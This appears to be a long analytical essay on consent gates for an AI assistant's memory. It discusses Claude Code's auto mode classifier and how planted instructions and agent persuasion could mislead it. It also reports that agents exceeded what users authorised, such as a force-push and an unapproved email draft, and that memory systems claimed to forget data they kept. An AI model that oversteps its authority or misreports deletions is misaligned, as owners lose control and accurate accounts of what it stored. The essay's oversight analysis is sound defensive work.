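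Participants largely agreed about diagnostic test results, but they were deciding whether to share data with a tool for a particular task. Their agreement doesn't mean an assistant can predict permission to store the epilepsy diagnosis. Someone may gladly send a test result to a hospital's booking system but not want an assistant to keep it in its notes for a year.

The test also left out more than half of the answers, those in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1% therefore applies only where people had already made up their minds. Wu and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept and would leave uncertain cases to the user.

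### Whether past approvals show what an owner wants

A program that predicts the owner's answers learns from past answers, which may reflect fatigue more than preference. If an owner approves every request without reading it, a program that always predicts "yes" will look perfectly accurate.

Wu and colleagues found that people's answers were fairly consistent, especially within one area of life. In entertainment, about 85% of participants were willing either to allow everything or to refuse everything. This consistency makes prediction possible, but it doesn't show that people chose carefully, because someone who approves requests without thinking would also give consistent answers.

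An approval from a careless owner is weak evidence of what the owner wants. Suppose the owner approves 97% of the records they want and 86% of those they don't, the latter being close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Suppose also that the agent starts with a 50% chance that the owner wants a certain kind of record. By Bayes' rule, one approval raises that chance to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.86), or about 53%. If the owner instead refuses, the chance falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.14), or about 18%. Ten approvals in a row would raise it to only about 77%, or less if the owner clicked through all ten at once.

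People can also misjudge which data an agent needs, even when they are paying attention. Wu and colleagues asked participants about privacy at the start and warned them that the agent might collect unnecessary data. When participants mistakenly believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those decisions would learn to share it too.

Yan's study shows how far answers at a prompt can differ from answers given in advance. The "ask" rules sent participants 56 overreach actions of a kind that the same person had earlier said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. Some people may have changed their minds when they saw the details. Whatever the reason, a predictor trained on the advance answers would refuse all 56 actions, while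 one trained on the answers at the prompts would often approve them.

Designers should treat refusals and approvals differently. A few refusals are enough to predict another, so the agent can leave a similar record unstored without asking. Predicting an approval takes more evidence, such as signs that the owner took time over an earlier request or edited the record. For sensitive data, the agent must still ask even when it confidently predicts a "yes", because a prediction doesn't give it permission.

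A predicted approval can still be useful as a proposal. Yan suggests that software look for a pattern in repeated decisions and offer the user a narrower rule to confirm. If an owner has approved five reminders from the same dentist, the settings page could offer to store such reminders without asking. The owner then makes the decision and can see and reverse it later, which they can't do with a pattern inside a model.

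The history a predictor learns from is also a record about the owner. A list of everything the owner has refused to share reveals something about them even if it doesn't include the data, so the history needs an expiry date and the same protection as the rest of the agent's memory.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode is the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, and its design is unusually well documented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an action can take one of three routes:

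1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all shell commands, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the reviewer.
2. The agent can create and edit files inside the project folder without review. Anthropic's reason is that the user can check these changes through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
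3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the computer and tasks for helper agents.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information, this time reasoning step by step.

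At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool results mainly because they may contain instructions planted by outsiders. The classifier also did worse in tests when it received both.

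When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way without telling the owner. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the owner, or stops if it is running without anyone to ask.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the owner's "deny" rules still block actions and explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided. Anthropic warns that an "ask" rule matching the beginning of a command can miss the same command in another form, and recommends a hook that inspects the full text when a limit must be strictly enforced.

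This design would need changes to work well as a memory gate. Edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so an agent that kept its notes there could write down the diagnosis without review. Version control would then keep the diagnosis even after the owner deleted it from the current file. The classifier also couldn't tell that the news of the divorce came from a friend's message, because that message reached the agent as a tool result. The gate would have to send every memory write to the reviewer, with a label showing where the information came from.

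### Mistaking an earlier remark for consent

In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of these overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but increases the misses. Suppose a reviewer of memory writes had the same error rates and an agent proposed 1,000 writes, 70 of them sensitive. The filter alone would miss about 5 sensitive records and stop 79 harmless ones. Both stages together would miss about 12 and stop 4. Nobody has measured these rates for memory, but the example shows that a designer has to choose between fewer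 misses and fewer needless stops. For sensitive data, it may be better to send whatever the filter flags to the owner than to let a second stage clear it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change that gained more than it lost.

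The documentation clearly states that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Getting a model to apply this rule every time is difficult. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude created an email draft without approval, seemingly for a similar reason.

This kind of mistake would be especially likely with memory, because people often mention a sensitive fact and ask for something in the same message. "I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy, so keep that in mind for Thursday" is a request about one day's plans, but a reviewer could mistake it for permission to store the diagnosis. The reviewer could also treat approval of a note about a clinic appointment as covering the illness itself. To avoid both errors, a gate should accept only a recorded answer to a request that showed the exact text, and should not infer consent from the conversation.

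### How automatic review became a default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for teams on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. It remained optional for Enterprise and API customers, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

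On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans over the following week. This would extend automatic review from programmers to people who use Claude for email and everyday tasks. Up to 12 November, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention neither the change nor a reversal, so they don't confirm that it happened on schedule.

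Anthropic's main evidence for the change is its tester study, in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

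In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

It also matters whether a reviewer blocks an action or passes it to the owner. The model in Yan's study flagged all seven overreach actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Blocking too many memory writes usually does less harm than stopping actions like that ride.

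Automatic review takes more of the decision away from the owner than a standing rule does, particularly when it is on by default. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions so that the user can retry them. An owner worried about what the agent stores in memory would benefit more from a list of the records that the reviewer approved.

### Assigning the four items

A memory gate can combine these methods in the order that Claude Code uses, with the owner's rules first and the reviewer after them. The gate must also prevent a prediction or an automatic reviewer from approving a record that the rule requires the agent to ask about, though either may drop a sensitive record or add a question. Both can mistake something else for consent, and this restriction keeps such a mistake from getting a sensitive record stored.

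For the four items from the assistant's day, the starting settings could be as follows.

| Item | Setting | Reason | When the owner might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis | Ask | It is useful but risky, and owners differ. A reviewer could mistake the mention of it for consent. | The owner decides never to store diagnoses and allows only practical notes such as "no hire cars". |
| Database password | Never | Storing it saves almost nothing and could expose every customer. An "ask" rule would let a tired owner approve it. | No change is needed, because a password manager can supply the password. |
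| Friend's divorce | Automatic review, which may leave it out but not approve it | The owner can't consent for the friend. A ban on all notes about other people would also exclude birthdays, so a model has to tell the two apart. | The owner tells the agent to remember it, and the gate then asks about a vaguer note such as "invite separately". |
| Preference for morning meetings | Allow | It is useful every week and could hurt almost nobody, so a question would waste attention. | The owner's habits change, or the note begins to reveal something in combination with others. |

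## Whether asking keeps the owner in control

With these default settings, the assistant routinely asks its owner about only one of the four items, the epilepsy diagnosis. Even if it asks clearly, the owner reads the request and the gate enforces the answer, the owner has decided only whether to store one sentence today. Sovereignty, the owner's final say, also covers what happens to that sentence afterwards.

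### The case for asking

When the agent asks first, the owner can refuse before the fact is copied into other records, which is when refusing is easiest. An owner who sees "Owner has epilepsy" in a request also learns that the agent collects diagnoses from messages about scheduling, and can set a standing rule against it. The owner can also correct mistakes before they affect anything. If a clinic was only testing for epilepsy, the owner can fix the record in a few seconds, before the error could affect travel bookings, forms and summaries.

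Wang and colleagues argue in their review of 21 agent products that no automatic check can fully replace the person. A model has to infer what its user wants from a usually imprecise prompt, and some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a better model couldn't recover it. If a second model checks the first, the same planted instructions can mislead both. This argument applies well to memory, because whether someone minds a record of their illness may depend on a jealous colleague or a pending insurance application that they have never mentioned to the assistant.

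Wang and colleagues also note that none of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That evidence, from April 2026, is now weaker because Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. Their main argument shows that the owner is the best source of the owner's wishes, but a click may not express those wishes. Similarly, in the off-switch game, waiting for a human helps only if the human's answer depends on the merits of the action.

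### What an approval needs in order to count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked what it takes for people to control a machine that acts by itself. They began with autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful control" but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person can be present and able to press a button but lack the information, options or mental capacity to control what matters.

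Their account sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

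An owner who would click "yes" whatever the request said may happen to want the record, but their reasons still don't determine what the assistant stores. The number of approvals therefore can't show that an owner is in control. To test that, someone has to change what the request says and see whether the owner's answer changes.

Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. In a passage quoted by *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this link "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person". That person does not have to decide at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

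Tracing explains why a standing rule can keep an owner in control without a question each time, provided the owner understood the rule when they set it. For example, an owner who knowingly set the rule "never store passwords" is still exercising control while they sleep. Clicking "always allow" to get rid of a prompt does not keep an owner in control of their health data if they didn't realise that the permission covered it.

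Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't discuss memory writes, but their conditions suggest four requirements for an approval:

- The owner understands what the record says and what could follow from storing it.
- The owner can refuse without losing unrelated functions.
- The answer decides what happens, because the gate enforces it.
- The owner can change or remove the record later if their reasons change.

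The account doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, and even one person's reasons can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. An owner rebooking a call wants to finish quickly, which is a proximal reason to say yes. The same owner may also want to keep their illness from their employer, which is a distal reason to say no. The paper also reports the view that a system should respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just those that move its user. An assistant that applied this view freely could overrule its owner for the owner's own good. A safer request would remind the owner of the distal reasons by stating who can read the record and for how long, then leave the choice to them.

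### When an approval mainly shifts the blame

A meaningless approval can leave the owner worse off than no request at all. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person nearest an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

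One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. News reports blamed human error, although the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and the control room's design had kept the operators from seeing the problem.

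An AI office assistant could put an employee in a similar position. Suppose it asks to "update memory to serve you better", the employee agrees, and the stored record turns out to contain a customer's diagnosis. If the record leaks, both the employer and the software company can blame the employee for agreeing. They couldn't have done so if the assistant had stored the record without asking.

The best reply is that this is an argument against bad requests, and that removing the question would also remove the employee's veto. A log that contains the exact request can also protect the employee, because it shows how little the assistant told them. This reply is convincing only if the employee can obtain the log and someone has checked whether people can judge such requests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for human oversight only after a test with planted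 errors at a realistic workload. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the framework treats the claim of oversight as refuted. For high-consequence claims that people would rely on, it also gives no credit for oversight that the developer measured itself.

### The agent's choice of questions

Even if the gate shows the exact text of every record, the agent chooses which records to propose and how to word them. "Owner has epilepsy" and "Owner prefers trains" could both come from the same conversation, but they present the owner with different decisions. The agent may never propose the version the owner would have preferred.

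An agent's ordinary replies also affect what there is to store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes simulations by Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin in which agents repeated or presupposed personal details from memory, prompting users to give replies that reinforced the stored profile. An agent that asks "How is the new medication?" may get an answer that becomes its next proposed record. The owner would approve or reject that record without noticing that the agent had drawn the information out. In the simulations, suppressing such references to memory in the agents' replies weakened this reinforcement and kept much of the benefit of personalisation.

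Human assistants also choose what to bring to their employers. The employers usually stay in charge by giving standing instructions, asking about things the assistant hasn't raised and sometimes looking through the files. An owner can do the same with an agent, and the gate can help by generating the less revealing options itself. But if the agent stores a record without asking when it should have asked, the owner has no chance to refuse and can find the record only by inspecting the memory.

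### Many small approvals

An owner could also read every request carefully, approve only individually harmless records, and still end up with a profile they would never have agreed to. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around 456 invented secrets in long conversations. The conversations stated each secret directly, but they also contained ordinary messages that revealed it only in combination. For example, a contract named a firm, an official filing named the firm's owner, and a dinner record named that person's spouse. A model never recovered a secret from the most useful single message, but it recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets from the combined evidence.

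These figures show that an owner who agrees to store each item hasn't agreed to store what the items reveal together, because the owner has never seen that. Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets to be recoverable, so the figures don't measure how often real memories reveal something when combined.

A gate can address this objection by checking what a new record would reveal in combination with existing ones and showing the owner the result. But the evidence for each secret was spread over eight sessions on average, and some of it shared no wording with the secret, so a similarity search would often miss the connection. The owner should therefore be able to ask what a stranger would conclude from the entire memory. Expiry dates help even when nobody notices a pattern. If the assistant stores one revealing detail a month and each expires after three months, only about three are in memory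 at once.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, including when to check with a person. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves much of this to the model's judgement. It says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

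The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a scope agreed in advance, which covers which side effects are acceptable and when the model should pause for approval. Under the Model Spec, the model should handle unclear requests by weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a wrong guess, an approach similar to Horvitz's.

Neither document clearly covers storing a diagnosis. Doing so destroys nothing, and its side effects may not appear for months, so a model could faithfully follow either document and still store the diagnosis without asking. The constitution comes closer to what a memory gate needs. It tells Claude to make relevant approvals easy to verify when it writes memories for itself, and to treat an approval relayed by an agent without the authority to give it as only a report that someone approved. Both companies revise these documents, and neither document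 enforces anything, so an owner still needs a gate outside the model.

### What control needs after the yes

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares handing control to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which is in writing, names a person, has limits and can be taken back. It claims that control handed to an agent today has none of these features. That claim is too broad, because a well-designed approval can name the agent, the record, the purpose and the expiry date in writing. Taking the permission back is harder, and the owner needs several tools for it.

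**Inspection.** The owner has to be able to see each record, where it came from and what the agent derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* calls this provenance visibility and requires a trail from each record back to the original event, through every summary and merge. ChatGPT offers part of this. OpenAI says it may list sources below an answer, such as an old chat or an email, but that the list may not show everything that influenced the answer.

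When an owner corrects "has epilepsy" to "tested for epilepsy, result negative", the assistant should also change the travel rule it based on the diagnosis. Hiding a fact doesn't correct it. For example, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original source in place.

**Expiry.** Frazier and Joseph warn that reviewing an agent's memory could become a new kind of personal administration. An expiry date removes a record even if the owner has forgotten it, but it can also remove context the owner would have wanted later.

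If the software recovers from a fault by loading last month's backup, it may bring back everything the owner has deleted since. The survey therefore requires the software to apply all current deletions and access limits to any memory it restores.

### How a deleted diagnosis survives

Suppose the owner approved the record "Owner has epilepsy, diagnosed this month" in March and deletes it in June. Like Alice's door code, its content could survive in several places:

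1. The settings page no longer shows the note, but the database may only have marked its space as free. The text stays in the file until something overwrites it.
2. The search index may hide the entry without erasing it.
3. The assistant's March summary and a profile entry based on it are separate records, so deleting the note doesn't change them.
4. The approval log contains the exact wording of the request as evidence of consent. A notification or an approval inbox may hold another copy.
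5. The original conversation still contains the owner's message about the diagnosis. A background job that reads old conversations may store the fact again.
6. The latest backup contains all of these copies.
7. If the owner types "forget that I have epilepsy", the software may store that sentence as well.

An assistant's assurance that it has forgotten something is poor evidence that it has. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget changed nothing in most of the memory systems tested, and a basic system that saves every message saved the request too. LangMem, another system, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, such as a street address. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it.

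Ameur and colleagues measured how much sensitive data survives deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as invented door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories from the conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. In another version, each record had its own key, and the software destroyed the keys of the deleted messages. This protected the remnants of those messages in the files, but the attacker still recovered 67 secrets from copies the model had written into other records.

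Linera makes each record's key depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that record. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every record derived from that message unreadable, including backup copies, without the software having to find them first. When Linera's developers tested it, the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

This protection also destroys useful records. When the owner deletes a message, the software can't identify which parts of a summary came from it, so the owner loses the whole summary. If the owner deletes a random share p of all messages, a record based on f messages has about a (1 − p)^f chance of surviving. When p is 1%, that chance is 96% for a record based on four messages and 37% for one based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when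 it had worked from four messages at a time. Designers who want precise deletion should therefore have the agent write small records from short passages. The software can also rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages, which restored the quality of the agent's answers in this test.

The approval log needs similar treatment. The gate can encrypt the wording of each request with a key that depends on the record's key. When the owner deletes the record, the wording becomes unreadable, but the log still shows that the owner approved storing a health record on a certain date and later withdrew approval.

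Methods of this kind don't remove a secret that the owner also mentioned elsewhere or that someone has already copied out. They also leave other evidence of the secret. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining evidence still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. After they deleted ten more messages, which a model chose from 20 candidates, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. The agents' own search found far fewer. In one system, it led to the right answer for only 17% to 29% of the secrets, although the surviving text was enough to recover at least 97%. An owner who tests a deletion by questioning the assistant could therefore wrongly conclude that the fact is gone.

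### The right to withdraw consent

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If the owner can approve a record with one tap, they shouldn't have to search through several settings pages to withdraw that approval. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. After a withdrawal, Article 17 requires the organisation to erase the data without undue delay, unless it has another legal ground for processing the data or an exception applies, such as needing the data to defend a legal claim. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more for complex or numerous requests.

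These rules are strongest when a company relies on consent. If it relies on a contract instead, withdrawing consent has no effect, although the person may still have a right to erasure for another reason. For health data, explicit consent is often the most plausible exception a consumer service can use.

Companies' published deletion periods often apply to only one kind of copy. OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleted saved memories, for example, covers only its logs. If the owner turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT use past chats, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the owner turns memory on again. Past conversations that used content from an app such as Gmail also remain after the owner disconnects the app. A diagnosis could therefore stay stored for years after the 30 days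 have passed.

### Whose say counts

The person using an assistant may not have the final say over its memory. Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace can manage some memory settings, and a parent or guardian can do so for a linked teenager's account. Turning memory off also doesn't disable what OpenAI describes as limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. Frazier and Joseph ask whether a future employer could gain access to an agent's memories by paying to integrate the agent, and whether a spouse or colleague could add entries without the owner's knowledge.

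The word "control" can hide these differences, so anyone who says a system is under control has to say who controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes fails to track its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or policy-makers. An AI office assistant that follows company policy perfectly might meet their conditions while its user has no say at all.

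Disputes are easier to settle if the designer separates the powers to forbid, approve and read a record. An employer has good reason to forbid notes on customers' health and to require its staff to keep certain business records, but the power to do these things doesn't entitle it to read an employee's diagnosis or approve storing it. In a household with a shared assistant, each adult should approve sensitive records about themselves, and one spouse shouldn't be able to approve them for the other. The provider needs enough access to run the service, but using the records for anything else, such as training models, should require separate approval.

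Separate stores make these limits easier to enforce. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments with simulated users in which a shared search returned one person's memories to another. Dividing the store by person prevented this, as did checking who owned each result. The software must also apply access changes promptly. When a colleague leaves a project, for example, the next handover note should exclude what they may no longer see. *R-BED* adds the rule that a helper agent never has more authority than whoever delegated the task, so an agent that can't approve a record can't pass the decision to a helper that can.

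### Memory on the owner's machine

Keeping the memory on the owner's own computer removes some of these rivals and changes the owner's job.

| | On the owner's machine | With a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The owner can open every file | The owner sees what the product displays |
| Deletion | The owner can remove any copy but has to find it | The provider removes copies on its own schedule |
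| Others who may gain access | Anyone who logs in, steals the computer or obtains a backup | Staff, administrators, attackers and authorities with a legal order |
| Text sent elsewhere | Whatever the agent retrieves, unless the model also runs locally | All of it |
| Legal claims | Usually none over a purely private store | Rights against the provider under laws such as the GDPR |

Local storage gives a careful owner more power but may leave a careless one less protected, because no company is responsible for deleting old files or encrypting backups. It also doesn't prevent copies. Databases leave deleted text in free space on a laptop as they do on a server, and the attacker in Ameur and colleagues' experiment could be someone who has stolen a laptop. If the assistant uses a hosted model, every note it retrieves leaves the machine, so an owner who wants to keep the diagnosis there needs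 a local store and either a local model or placeholders.

### A checklist for claims of control

Someone who wants to judge whether an owner is in control of an agent's memory can ask these questions:

1. Who has the final say? The claim should name the person and everyone who can overrule them, read the memory or add to it.
2. Can anything enter memory without passing the gate? Files, summaries, logs and helper agents all count.
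3. Does each request show the exact record, its source, its purpose, its readers and its expiry date?
4. Do answers depend on what the request says? Look for a test with planted bad requests at a normal workload, run by someone other than the developer.
5. Do refusal and silence both keep the record out, including reworded versions? If the owner can't block a record, reject the claim.
6. Can the owner see the whole memory, including derived records, and ask what it reveals in combination?
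7. Does a deletion reach summaries, indexes, logs, the approval request and backups, and by what date? Someone should have searched the stored files for the deleted text, since the assistant's own answers can't settle this.
8. Do deletions still hold after the software restores an old backup?
9. Is withdrawing an approval as easy as giving it?
10. If a record does harm, can the owner obtain the log, and does the company accept responsibility for what its request left out?
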